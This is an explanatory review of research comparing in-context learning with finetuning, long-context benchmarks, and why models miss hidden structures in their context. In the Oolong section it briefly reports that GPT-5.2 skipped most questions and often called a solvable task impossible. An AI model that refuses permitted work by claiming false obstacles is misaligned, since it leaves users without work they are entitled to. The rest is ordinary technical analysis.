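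Their main models were small models from 2023 and 2024, including three versions of Meta's Llama 2 with different context windows. They gave the version with the longest window up to 2,000 examples, in contexts of up to 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points. The table shows its results on each dataset.

| Dataset | Categories | Best accuracy | Examples needed to reach 95% of the best accuracy |
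|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 90% | 75 |
| TREC-fine (narrower types) | 50 | 77% | 500 |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 88% | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 88% | 750 |
| Clinic-150 (requests on many subjects) | 151 | 89% | 1,000 |

Accuracy generally kept improving for longer on datasets with more categories, partly because it takes more random examples before one from the right category is likely to appear. When the researchers removed half the categories from Banking-77 and Clinic-150, accuracy levelled off after fewer examples. The same change had no consistent effect on the datasets with fewer categories, so the number of categories can't be the whole explanation.

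Larger models of the time levelled off fairly early. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Both models were free to invent categories, and some of their improvement came from doing so less often. Bertsch and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Agarwal and others, which found that Google's Gemini 1.5 kept improving beyond the usual handful of examples at both classifying and generating text.

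### Finetuning on the same examples

Bertsch and colleagues also finetuned Llama 2 on different amounts of the same data, using both LoRA and full finetuning. They replaced the part of the network that predicts words with one that could output only the categories.

With relatively few examples, in-context learning generally did better than LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never matched the best in-context result, even when it had more examples. Full finetuning gave the highest accuracy on most datasets, but it needed far more examples than the context window could hold. On Clinic-150, neither LoRA nor full finetuning beat in-context learning with the same number of examples.

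The researchers gave finetuning one unfair advantage by training for 30 epochs, measuring accuracy on the test questions after each one, and keeping the best result. This makes the success of in-context learning more convincing. But they tuned the finetuning settings on only one dataset and did not try methods designed for small amounts of data.

In-context learning was more sample-efficient than finetuning here, but in the hidden-structure experiment it mostly failed to learn from documents that contained enough evidence. Finetuning can still be the better choice for someone with plenty of examples and many questions to answer. The researchers point out that finetuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to putting 1,000 in every prompt, because each answer then takes much less compute.

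### Finding examples or learning a rule?

Extra examples could help the model form a better general rule for telling the categories apart, or they could just make it more likely to find an example that closely resembles the question and copy its category. Bertsch and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of the gain, and they have some good evidence for it.

On Banking-77, a search program was used to pick examples that shared words with each question. Accuracy was 51.5 points higher than with random selection when the context held one example, but only 4.9 points higher when it held 1,500. A large random selection probably already includes a few close matches, so searching for them adds little.

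The researchers then restricted which examples could attend to each other. Normally each example can attend to all the earlier ones. They divided 500 Banking-77 examples into ten blocks of 50 and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block. The question could still attend to all 500 examples. Accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%, so the model hardly needed direct attention between distant examples.

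Some attention beyond the block was still necessary. When each example could attend only to its own block of 50, accuracy fell to 18.7%. In a separate test, accuracy was close to zero when blocks had fewer than ten examples, even though each example could also attend to the neighbouring blocks and the first block.

The order of the examples also mattered. With 1,169 Clinic-150 examples in context, grouping them by category reduced accuracy by 25.7 points. The researchers suggest the model needs to process examples of different categories close together. If it had only been looking up the nearest match, the order should have mattered much less.

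The attention test doesn't completely rule out that the model learns a rule. The question could attend to all 500 examples, so the model could still combine them when it processes the question. Information can also travel between distant blocks over several layers. If each layer can carry it forward two blocks, five layers are enough to take it from the first block to the tenth.

Finding a close match helps only if the match contains something like the answer. The bank customers' messages in Banking-77 are labeled with their categories, but none of the documents about City 50337 contain the name Paris. If in-context learning works mostly by finding relevant examples, it's not very surprising that it can do well on Banking-77 and badly on hidden structures.

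### Why later examples add less

A model may use each new example less effectively even as its accuracy keeps rising. In the experiment from the previous section, Joo and Klabjan trained small transformers to predict curves made of sine and cosine waves, without telling them how many waves each curve contained. The transformers fell further behind an ideal learner as the accuracy target got harder.

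Joo and Klabjan explain this by splitting the model's error into two parts. The first is the error that even an ideal learner would make with the same examples, which shrinks as examples are added. The second is the excess error from using the examples imperfectly, which is essentially the decoding loss from the previous section. In their experiments, the excess error stopped shrinking after relatively few examples.

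A simple approximation from their paper shows why this matters more for harder targets. Suppose the ideal learner's error after *t* examples is *C*/√*t*, where *C* is a constant, and the model always has an extra error of *ε*. To bring the total error down to *q*, the ideal learner needs (*C*/*q*)² examples and the model needs (*C*/(*q* − *ε*))². The ratio is:

(*q* / (*q* − *ε*))²

With *ε* = 0.01, the model needs 1.11 times as many examples to reach an error of 0.2, and 1.56 times as many to reach 0.05. Its error can never get down to 0.01, however many examples it has.

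The transformers had trained on prompts of 50 examples, and the inefficiency began before the test prompts exceeded that length, so unfamiliar lengths can't be the whole cause. Larger models and longer training prompts reduced the excess error, but it still didn't disappear as examples accumulated. The paper concludes that the problem is built into in-context learning. That conclusion is probably too strong for commercial language models, because the transformers tested were small and learned only one kind of mathematical function. The mathematical argument also depends on the assumption that some excess error always remains.

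### The advertised window and the usable one

A model with a context window of a million tokens can accept that much text, but how much of it the model can use depends on the task.

The best current models are very good at finding specific passages in a long context. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a long conversation contains eight similar passages, and the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the third. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with 512,000 to a million.

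Questions that depend on the whole text are harder. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from collections of short texts like those in the classification datasets above, but without the category labels. The model must categorize each text and then answer a question about the whole collection, such as which category is most common. Other questions ask about particular users or changes over time. The counting questions resemble the Coins task, where a coin's bias showed only in how often each result appeared.

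When the text grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 91% to 62%, and GPT-5's fell from 86% to 46%. Most of the difficulty was in finding the relevant texts and adding up the results rather than in classifying the texts, since supplying the correct categories improved the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points.

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested the newer GPT-5.4 on Oolong and on RULER, an older benchmark that consists largely of retrieval tasks:

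| Length of text | RULER | Oolong | Oolong by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 95% | 72% | 23% |
| 40,000 tokens | 95% | 60% | 18% |
| 160,000 tokens | 93% | 56% | 19% |
| 320,000 tokens | 95% | 48% | 16% |

Each of these Oolong scores comes from only 30 questions, so small differences mean little. But the original study used 400 questions at each length and found the same downward trend. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and they may do better.

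Some of the decline comes from models not answering, rather than from difficulty combining evidence. With 256,000 tokens of text, Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions because it used up its output allowance while reasoning. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, often describing the task as impossible, and got about half of those right.

Dividing the work can help. Sandlund finetuned a much smaller model to split a text among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens, and then combine their results. On texts of 40,000 tokens or more, the smaller model did roughly as well as GPT-5.4 with the full text in context. This suggests that the individual steps are fairly easy and the hard part is keeping track of so many items at once.

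Longer texts make Oolong's questions harder, since counting 2,000 items is more work than counting 100, so falling scores don't show that extra evidence makes models worse. But extra documents about City 50337 give more evidence for the same answer, and a model could ignore most of them and still find the city.

### Searching among near misses

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) kept the text length fixed and varied the difficulty of the search. They filled about 128,000 tokens with random strings of letters and asked models to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6, with a high level of reasoning, succeeded 97% of the time.

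The researchers then added eight decoys, each in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. Opus succeeded only 1% of the time when the decoys were scattered through the text, but 98% of the time when similar decoys were close to the correct sequence. Evidently, the model could tell the correct sequence from the decoys once it had located the right part of the text. In word lists from real documents, scattered decoys lowered its success rate much less, from 61% to 49%.

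Both models did much worse without reasoning. On the original task without decoys, Opus then succeeded 25% of the time and GPT-5.4 2%. With reasoning, the most common cause of failure was running out of the 16,000 tokens allowed for output. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's success rate on the original task from 62% to 92%. But even with the higher limit, its success rate fell to 10% when the researchers used shorter strings, so that the same number of tokens held 60,000 strings instead of 26,000.

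These results suggest that the 2024 hidden-structure test was especially demanding, because GPT-3.5 had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They also suggest that a context's token count is a poor measure of its difficulty.

Newer models still do worse with longer contexts. In the GraphWalks test, a model gets a long list of connections between points and has to trace paths through them. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. On a simpler GraphWalks task, finding the points that lead directly to a given point, it scored 97.5 with a million tokens.

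Accuracy can also depend on where the evidence appears. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found that accuracy was lowest when the sentence containing the answer was near the middle of the text.

A longer context window can still help. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 long tasks, in which the model could also save notes to files. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the longer window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

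### How the training window affects what a model stores

The size of the context window used in training can affect how much a model learns from its documents. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) argues that there is a trade-off: if useful information is already in the training context, the model can reduce its loss by reading it there, so training puts less pressure on it to store that information in its weights.

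Researchers pretrained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on long books, using windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. For each model size, they kept the text and the number of training steps the same. They tested the models on questions with no supporting documents. Accuracy on language understanding and general knowledge rose until the training window reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined. When they kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context, both the improvement and the decline disappeared.

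Their finetuning experiment comes closer to comparing context with weights. They used LoRA to train Qwen3 models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all of them were about the question's subject. Training with a larger share of relevant documents made the models better at answering when the test documents supported the correct answer. It also made them worse at answering without documents, and easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer.

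A model with a long context can always ignore the extra text and behave like one with a short context, so the minimum amount of information its weights need to hold for a given level of accuracy can't increase as the context gets longer. This proves that a model with a longer context could store less and still reach the same accuracy, but not that training will lead it to do so. As further evidence, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that informative contexts shifted the gradient towards the attention parts of the network and away from the feed-forward parts, which researchers often link to stored knowledge.

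The pretrained models were tiny by current standards, so the best window for them is weak evidence about the best window for a frontier model. But the trade-off could affect how well finetuning teaches a hidden structure. In the city experiment, each document was a separate training example. The researchers didn't test putting a hundred documents about the same city into each example, which might have led the model to rely on the earlier distances and store less about the city.

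### Rising, flat and falling curves

Adding examples tends to improve accuracy when any new example might closely match the question, especially if there are many categories to cover. The gains can be less regular on other tasks. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested eleven models with up to 64,000 tokens of context. Most kept improving at summarisation as examples were added, but more and more slowly. On science and symbolic reasoning, some models improved while others hardly changed.

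A flat curve can mean that the model has learned nearly everything it can or that it has learned nothing, so it needs to be compared with a baseline. Llama 2's curve levelled off early on TREC because the model was already close to its best accuracy of 90%. GPT-3.5's curve for Parity Learning was flat because the model never found the values. Flat curves near the baseline are more likely when no single document comes close to giving the answer, as in Parity Learning.

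Performance often falls when a longer text adds more items to count or more decoys to reject. Declines seem to be less common when the extra documents are just further examples of the same task. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues saw no significant declines in their datasets. On Mixture of Functions, however, GPT-3.5 did worse as the number of documents rose. The extra documents gave the model more examples of both functions to separate, but nobody has shown that this caused the decline.

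As the context gets longer, the same model's accuracy can change very differently from task to task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on three tasks, with 30 trials at each length. The model retrieved a fact from a fixed position perfectly with up to 28,000 tokens of context, and at that length it still identified the most common words with 90% accuracy. But when it had to follow a variable through six steps, its accuracy was down to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

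## Why can a model miss a structure that its context contains?

In the parity test, GPT-3.5 had about ten times as many documents as an ideal learner would need, but it couldn't find the values. A forward pass may have too few steps to work them out. Or the model may encode the structure in its hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute, but be unable to use it to answer the question. The evidence for the second explanation is more direct, but it comes from a different kind of task.

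### Too few steps in a forward pass

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Adding documents gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers.

Finetuning doesn't have this limit. The city models trained on 25,225 documents in batches of 32, or about 790 updates. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a weak link between City 50337 and Paris can affect how the model processes later documents. This could matter a lot for a problem like parity, which Gaussian elimination solves by using the result of each step in the next.

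In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied which rules transformers, the networks behind most language models, can learn in context. They trained small transformers from scratch on prompts that each had a new hidden rule. Each prompt gave a series of examples, which were strings of 0s and 1s with labels, and the model had to predict the next label. For comparison, they trained a separate small network on the examples from a single prompt, and tried the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar examples.

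| Hidden rule | Examples | Transformer, in context | Small network, trained on the examples | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain variables, out of 28, all have the right values | 70 | 100% | 94% | 81% |
| Most of certain variables, out of 28, are 1 | 100 | 92% | 84% | 68% |
| An odd number of 2 variables, out of 10, are 1 | 140 | 54% | 100% | 82% |
| An odd number of 3 variables, out of 20, are 1 | 140 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
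| An odd number of certain variables, out of 20, are 1 | 140 | 51% | 51% | 49% |

The last three rules are parity problems, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. They have the same mathematical form as Parity Learning, in which the model had to find which of eight variables equal 1.

On the easiest parity problem, training a network on the examples worked perfectly, while in-context learning did little better than guessing. So a model can fail to learn in a forward pass from data that is sufficient for learning through gradient updates. But training also failed on the two harder problems, even though Gaussian elimination could solve both with 140 examples.

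Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that transformers may not be able to carry out Gaussian elimination in context, because they process their inputs in parallel and elimination requires sequential steps. They don't prove this, and even if true, it would rule out only one method. In the 2024 experiment, four of the eight variables equalled 1, which leaves 70 possible sets of values. A network could in principle check all 70 against the documents at once and keep the one that fits, which requires few sequential steps. A transformer's fixed depth becomes a more serious obstacle when there are too many variables to check every possible set this way.

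A lack of layers probably doesn't explain why the transformers failed on the easiest parity problem. The researchers trained a transformer to apply the nearest-neighbour method, which gets 82% on this problem, and it learned to do so perfectly. A transformer can therefore do much better than 54%, but it didn't learn to when trained on parity. The gradients fell almost to zero after a few iterations, and the researchers don't settle why.

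Transformers did learn this kind of rule when every prompt began with examples in which exactly one relevant variable was 1 and all other variables were 0. From these examples, the model could identify the relevant variables one at a time, and it then predicted every later label correctly.

More layers don't always help either. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared models that apply the same number of layers in a forward pass but reach that depth differently. A model that started shallow and grew to twelve layers during training by copying its own layers predicted strings from unfamiliar artificial languages better than a standard twelve-layer model. In an image-labelling task that the models could solve only from context, a standard four-layer model learned the task earlier than a twelve-layer one, and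 both ended up close to 100% accuracy.

There is a limit to what a forward pass can do, but nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 reached it in the hidden-structure tasks.

### What theories of in-context learning predict

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. In their mathematical model, a hidden concept generates each pretraining document, and a network that predicts text well has to infer the concept from the words so far. It can then treat the examples in a prompt as evidence about a concept in the same way:

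*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | concept, prompt) × *p*(concept | prompt)

The sum is over all possible concepts. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, under certain assumptions. The most important are that the network has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the examples distinguish the right concept from the others.

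For the city documents, the concept might be "City 50337 is a code name for Paris". An ideal Bayesian predictor would find it unless pretraining had made this kind of document seem extremely unlikely. The theory can therefore explain GPT-3.5's failure by assuming that the model gave the concept too low a prior probability, but it can explain almost any failure in the same way. The theory also describes the best prediction without showing that a fixed number of layers can compute it.

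Johannes von Oswald and colleagues suggested in 2023 that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. The simplest case is a linear model that predicts a number *y* from a list of numbers *x* by computing *w*·*x*, where *w* is a list of weights. Suppose *w* starts at zero and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. One gradient step with learning rate *η* gives:

*w* = *η* Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

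The prediction for a new input *x* is then:

*w*·*x* = *η* Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*x*)

An attention layer computes this if *x* is the query, each *x*ᵢ is a key, each *y*ᵢ is a value, and the layer uses the products directly instead of turning them into weights with the exponential function. One layer can therefore imitate one step of training without changing the network's own weights, and a stack of layers can imitate several steps.

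If language models learned like this, the number of layers would limit the number of steps. A model with 100 layers could take about 100 steps, compared with about 790 in the city finetuning. Each step would also be much less powerful, because it would adjust a small model represented in the hidden states, while finetuning can adjust the whole network.

The evidence for this theory comes mainly from simple problems, which Kapl, von Oswald and colleagues call "restricted regression settings". Gradient descent on a linear model can't learn parity, however many steps it takes. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, a baseline that uses the same formula as the single step above scored 81% on the majority rule but only 49% on the easiest parity problem.

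Neither theory establishes why GPT-3.5 failed, because both describe how a transformer could learn from its context. A language model trained on ordinary text may do something different or less reliable.

### A map that the model doesn't use

A model might also find the structure and still give the wrong answer. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with hidden maps. They assigned unrelated words to 16 or 25 positions, arranged in a grid or along a line. For the grids, the model saw a random walk, which is a list where each word is next to the previous one on the map. For the lines, it saw randomly chosen pairs of neighbours. The text never described the map, so the model could only infer it from which words appeared together.

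The researchers used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a model called OLMo 2. These are open models, so they could examine the hidden states directly. They averaged each word's vectors over a stretch of the walk, then measured how close together neighbouring words were:

energy = (sum of squared distances between neighbours) / (sum of squared distances between all pairs)

A low value means neighbours on the map have similar vectors. They also checked whether words far apart on the map had vectors that were far apart. As the walk got longer, the hidden states generally came to resemble the map, although in some cases the resemblance later faded. This replicated a 2025 finding by Park and colleagues.

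In the first test, the model had to predict a word that could come next. It usually gave a valid neighbour when it continued the walk directly, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and it had to answer in its reply. The only difference was that some instructions and formatting came between the walk and the answer. The hidden states reflected the map about equally well in both cases, and longer walks didn't solve the problem.

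In the second test, which the researchers call adaptive world modelling, the model has to use the map for a new task. After the walk, the prompt shows pairs of words that follow a rule, such as "move two squares down", and then gives a new word to apply the rule to. The prompt usually included ten example pairs, or six for the two-step rule on the small grid. All the open models struggled, and their best results on grids were about 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules on the small grid.

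Even 40% may overstate what the models could do. For the one-step rule, a model can guess any word that appeared next to the given word in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculate that this guess would be right 33% of the time on the small grid. On lines it is right more than half the time, because each word has at most two neighbours.

A model could also score 33% on the two-step rule by picking at random from the words that the examples and question don't use. The rule maps words in the top two rows to words in the bottom two, so the six example pairs use twelve of the sixteen words. The question uses a thirteenth, which leaves three.

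The researchers then gave the models the map by listing every word's coordinates. Some models now scored above 75% on the small grid, so they could often learn the rule from the examples when they had the map. They mainly struggled to use a map that they had to infer. The hidden states also matched the map less closely for words in the example pairs than for words in the walk, so the model may have partly stopped representing the words in the pairs as places on the map.

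One weakness in this argument is that hidden states can resemble a map without containing a usable one. If a layer mixes each word's vector with those of the words just before it, neighbours automatically become more similar. The resemblance shows that the information is there, but the model might need much more computation to work out which word is two squares down.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) got models to use the map more by adding up to 32 solved examples of the whole task before the real question. Each had its own walk, example pairs and answer, with the words in different positions, so the model couldn't copy the answer. This improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. It helped even when the solved examples used maps of a different shape.

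The solved examples didn't improve the map itself. A linear probe, a small model trained to read the map from the hidden states, did about equally well with and without them. But with solved examples, the map moved to a different part of the hidden states, and the model relied on it more. Matsutani and colleagues compared the harm to predictions from erasing the map with the harm from erasing random information, and found that the map's erasure did more additional harm when the context included solved examples.

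This is good evidence that a model can hold a structure in its hidden states but fail to use it until something else in the prompt triggers its use. In terms of the earlier formula, some of the decoding loss disappears without a change to the model's weights. Solved examples with other code names might have helped GPT-3.5 find City 50337, but there is no evidence that its hidden states contained the city's location.

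### Models that do find the structure

Some models infer quite complicated structures in context. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained a transformer with only four layers on equations such as "ab = c", where each letter stands for an element of a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and follows certain rules. The letters' meanings changed with every prompt, so the model had to work out how they combined from up to 200 equations.

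The model became almost perfect, even when neither the equation it had to complete nor its reverse, "ba", appeared in the prompt. It also did well on groups that were not in its training data. Todd and colleagues found that it had learned several methods. For example, it could identify the letter that leaves others unchanged, as 1 does in multiplication, and rule out answers that the other equations had already used.

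The model did much worse on problems that required chaining equations together, scoring about 60%. For example, if the prompt contains ab = c, bd = e and cd = f, then ae = f because a(bd) = (ab)d. The lower score fits the idea that a model with few layers can carry out only a few steps, though the researchers didn't test whether more layers would help.

That model had been trained specifically for the task. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, used ordinary pretrained models, mainly small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with no extra training. They arranged a few random tokens into blocks with different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and repeated the blocks many times in a random sequence. The token after "c" depends on which block the model is in. In a harder version, the blocks themselves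 formed larger repeating blocks.

All the models learned to predict these sequences. They relied on induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and attend to what came next. Some of these heads learned to attend only to occurrences in the right kind of block. When the researchers switched off all the induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

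Saanum and colleagues also found heads that carry information about the preceding tokens forward, which lets the model tell the blocks apart. When they switched off one of these heads in one model, an induction head in the next layer still found tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but almost completely lost the ability to pick them from the right block.

These results are consistent with those of Lepori and colleagues. The Qwen models had to continue the sequence they were reading. The open models in the map experiment could do that too, but they failed when they had to answer a different kind of question about the same structure. Similarly, "What is City 50337?" is a different kind of question from any the documents answer. This explanation fits Parity Learning less well, because GPT-3.5 couldn't predict new documents there either.

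### Does written reasoning solve the problem?

A chain of thought avoids the limit of a single forward pass, and working out eight parity values takes less than a page. Written reasoning can also turn an implicit map in the hidden states into an explicit one in the text, and the open models could use explicit maps fairly well.

Lepori and colleagues tested four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These write out long chains of thought before they answer. The results depended on the shape of the map:

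- On lines, some of the models did much better than the open models with the one-step and two-step rules.
- On grids, accuracy collapsed.

The grid is harder partly because each word can have four neighbours instead of two, and the model has to distinguish "down" from "right". Most of the reasoning models could name a valid next word on the grids, but that only requires finding one pair of neighbours in the text.

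The researchers then looked for the cause in the two Gemini models. Both scored close to 100% once the prompt spelled out the grid, so they had no trouble learning the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, which the test counted as correct even if they put the words in the wrong places. Telling models the size of the grid helped, but they still made mistakes.

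Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse when limited to 128 reasoning tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning, especially when predicting the next word on a line. The researchers speculate that without written reasoning, Flash had to rely on its hidden states instead of a faulty argument. Much stronger models have come out since these tests, so the results on grids may be out of date.

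Reasoning models do better when the hidden structure is an arithmetic rule. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by swapping the meanings of + and ×, reversing the digits of every number or adding a constant to each result. The models, all of which could reason step by step, each saw up to 512 worked examples and had to answer a new question.

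| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 40% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-5 nano | 19% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 74% | 84% | 88% |

The scores start at about 20% because the ordinary answer is sometimes also correct under the new rule. The two GPT-5 models had learned to reason at length, which probably helped, but they differ from GPT-4o-mini in many other ways.

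O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models with the rule stated and no examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71%, much better than with 512 examples and no rule, so its main difficulty was finding the rule. GPT-5 scored 84%, slightly less than with 512 examples. At least for simple arithmetic, a good reasoning model can learn about as much from examples as from an explanation.

Prior knowledge was another obstacle. When + and × swapped meanings, the largest Qwen2.5 model got about 45% right with 512 examples. When meaningless letters replaced the operators, it got 99.6%. In Bayesian terms, the model gave too much weight to the symbols' usual meanings. This can't explain the failures with City 50337 or the parity variables, because those names had no earlier meaning.

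### Harder rules and more examples

Two other benchmarks from early 2025 gave less encouraging results. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) took functions from introductory programming exercises and showed models between 4 and 2,048 input-output examples. The best of fifteen models, OpenAI's o1-mini, got less than 70% right, and most got less than 40%. Many stopped improving by 256 examples.

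To find out why, Yan and colleagues compared adding new examples with repeating the same 16 many times. New examples gave better results, so the models were combining some of the extra evidence. But the advantage shrank beyond 512 examples. The researchers concluded that the models could find the examples but got distracted when they had to combine too much information.

Asking for a chain of thought made most models do worse, and the harm grew with the number of examples. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model can copy a direct pattern from inputs to outputs more easily than it can produce an explanation that none of the examples contain. But the two best models, o1-mini and o1-preview, were both trained to reason, so training a model to reason well may help with this kind of problem even if telling an ordinary model to write out its reasoning does not.

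*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "change *a* to *b* whenever it comes after *b*". The prompt stated what kind of rule to look for and included enough examples to identify the rules with certainty. The model had to write down the full set of rules, and the main score was the share of cases in which its rules reproduced every example.

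OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score on the main leaderboard, at only 5.7%. This score understates its performance because the average gives far more weight to the hardest problems, which no model solved. With a more even weighting, it scored 34%. It also often found most of the rules. In one difficult setting, it recovered 63% to 73% of them, but its full set of rules reproduced all the examples in only 10% to 30% of cases.

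Adding new examples beyond the minimum reduced the models' score almost to zero, while repeating the original examples lowered it less, so the length of the prompt can't be the main reason for the drop. Hua and colleagues say the models seem to become confused or overwhelmed. This resembles what happened to GPT-3.5 on Mixture of Functions, although GPT-3.5, unlike these models, couldn't write out its reasoning.

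These published scores cover models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't tell us how well current models would do.

### What changes when a model can run code

Code can help a model search for a rule or apply one it has already found.

Yan and colleagues tested the first. The model read the examples and wrote a function that should reproduce them, and a computer then ran the function on the new input. With 1,024 examples, the results were:

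| Model | Answering as usual | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 25% | 36% |

The benefit was small for most models, which isn't very surprising, because the model still had to find the rule from the examples. The program only prevented mistakes in applying the rule. The model wrote one program per question and had no chance to test it on the examples and correct it.

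Searching with code could help much more. A program can try all 256 sets of parity values in a fraction of a second, or count thousands of coin flips without miscounting. For City 50337, it could compare the distances in the documents with those from every large city and pick the closest match. The network's layers then no longer limit the number of sequential steps, and the model doesn't have to keep all the evidence in its hidden states.

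Hua and colleagues recognised that code could defeat the purpose of their benchmark, because fast algorithms for finding the rewriting rules already exist. They recommend against using these algorithms, so that the benchmark measures the model's own reasoning, and they added a second leaderboard partly for this reason. Using the algorithms is fine for someone who only wants the answer.

The model still has to decide what to search for. This is easy with parity, since the documents are written almost as equations. It's harder when the documents don't suggest any particular kind of structure. A program that compares distances will find Paris only if the model first hypothesizes that "City 50337" is a real city.

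## Does failure in context show that the finetuned model did more than memorise?

*Connecting the Dots* treats the in-context failures as evidence that finetuned models don't just recall documents and work out the answer when asked. The paper makes this argument in a few lines. Written out in full, it looks like this:

1. A finetuned model that names the hidden structure either learned it during training, or memorised the documents and works the structure out when asked.
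2. Working it out from memorised documents in one forward pass is no easier than working it out from documents in the context window.
3. The model can't work it out from documents in the context window.
4. So the finetuned model probably learned the structure during training.

The two options in the first premise would leave different things in the weights. If the model learned the structure in training, researchers should be able to find some trace of Paris in the weights, but if it works out the city every time, they would find only the documents. Evans, one of the paper's authors, concedes in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that a finetuned model could in principle be reasoning inside its forward pass when it answers.

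### Is it easier to work from memory?

The second premise is plausible because recalling a document uses some of the model's layers. A document in the context is available from the first layer, but the model has to reconstruct a memorised one before combining it with anything else.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, give good evidence for this. They finetuned six small open models on biomedical and academic facts that the models didn't already know. One fact was that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another was that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts. But they correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two facts, such as which drug targets the protein expressed in the embryo. If two memorised facts are this hard to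 combine, combining dozens of distances should be harder.

The same models scored much higher, 77% to 98%, when they had to find what two facts had in common, such as the protein that carries two given drugs. This is a minor concern for the argument, because finding a city from distances is more like looking for a common answer than following a chain. But the protein appears in each of the memorised drug facts, whereas Paris appears in none of the distance documents.

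The argument works only because GPT-3.5 had to answer without a chain of thought. With written reasoning, a model could memorise first and work things out later. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach Gemini 2.5 Flash to write down relevant facts from memory and reason from them. On syllogisms, the trained model did about as well as a model with the whole dataset in context. It also applied this method to a second set of facts that it had memorised but never practised reasoning about.

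### Did the researchers test the right model?

The model that failed in context was the original GPT-3.5, not the finetuned one. Finetuning on 25,225 documents about distances and directions might have made the model better at geography in general. It could then identify a city from distances it learned in training, even though the original model couldn't do so from distances given in context. Training rewards this ability to some extent, since a model that can combine what it has learned about Sydney and Santiago will make better predictions about other cities.

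The best reply is that narrow finetuning also damages skills. In Parity Learning, every answer in the training data was 0 or 1, and the finetuned models often gave a number when the question called for something else. For four kinds of question, Treutlein and colleagues had to add worked examples with other variables to restore some of the original model's abilities. The model also saw each city, coin and parity document separately in training, so it got no practice at combining several documents in its context. A large gain in skill therefore seems unlikely, but the researchers didn't test the finetuned models with the documents in context, so they can't rule it out.

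### Did it have enough documents in context?

The in-context model saw at most 200 documents, while finetuning used thousands. An ideal learner could answer almost every question from 200 documents, but a real model might need more repetition. For the cities, the difference is smaller than it looks, because the 5,045 documents about each city contain only about 1,000 different facts, most of them phrased in five ways.

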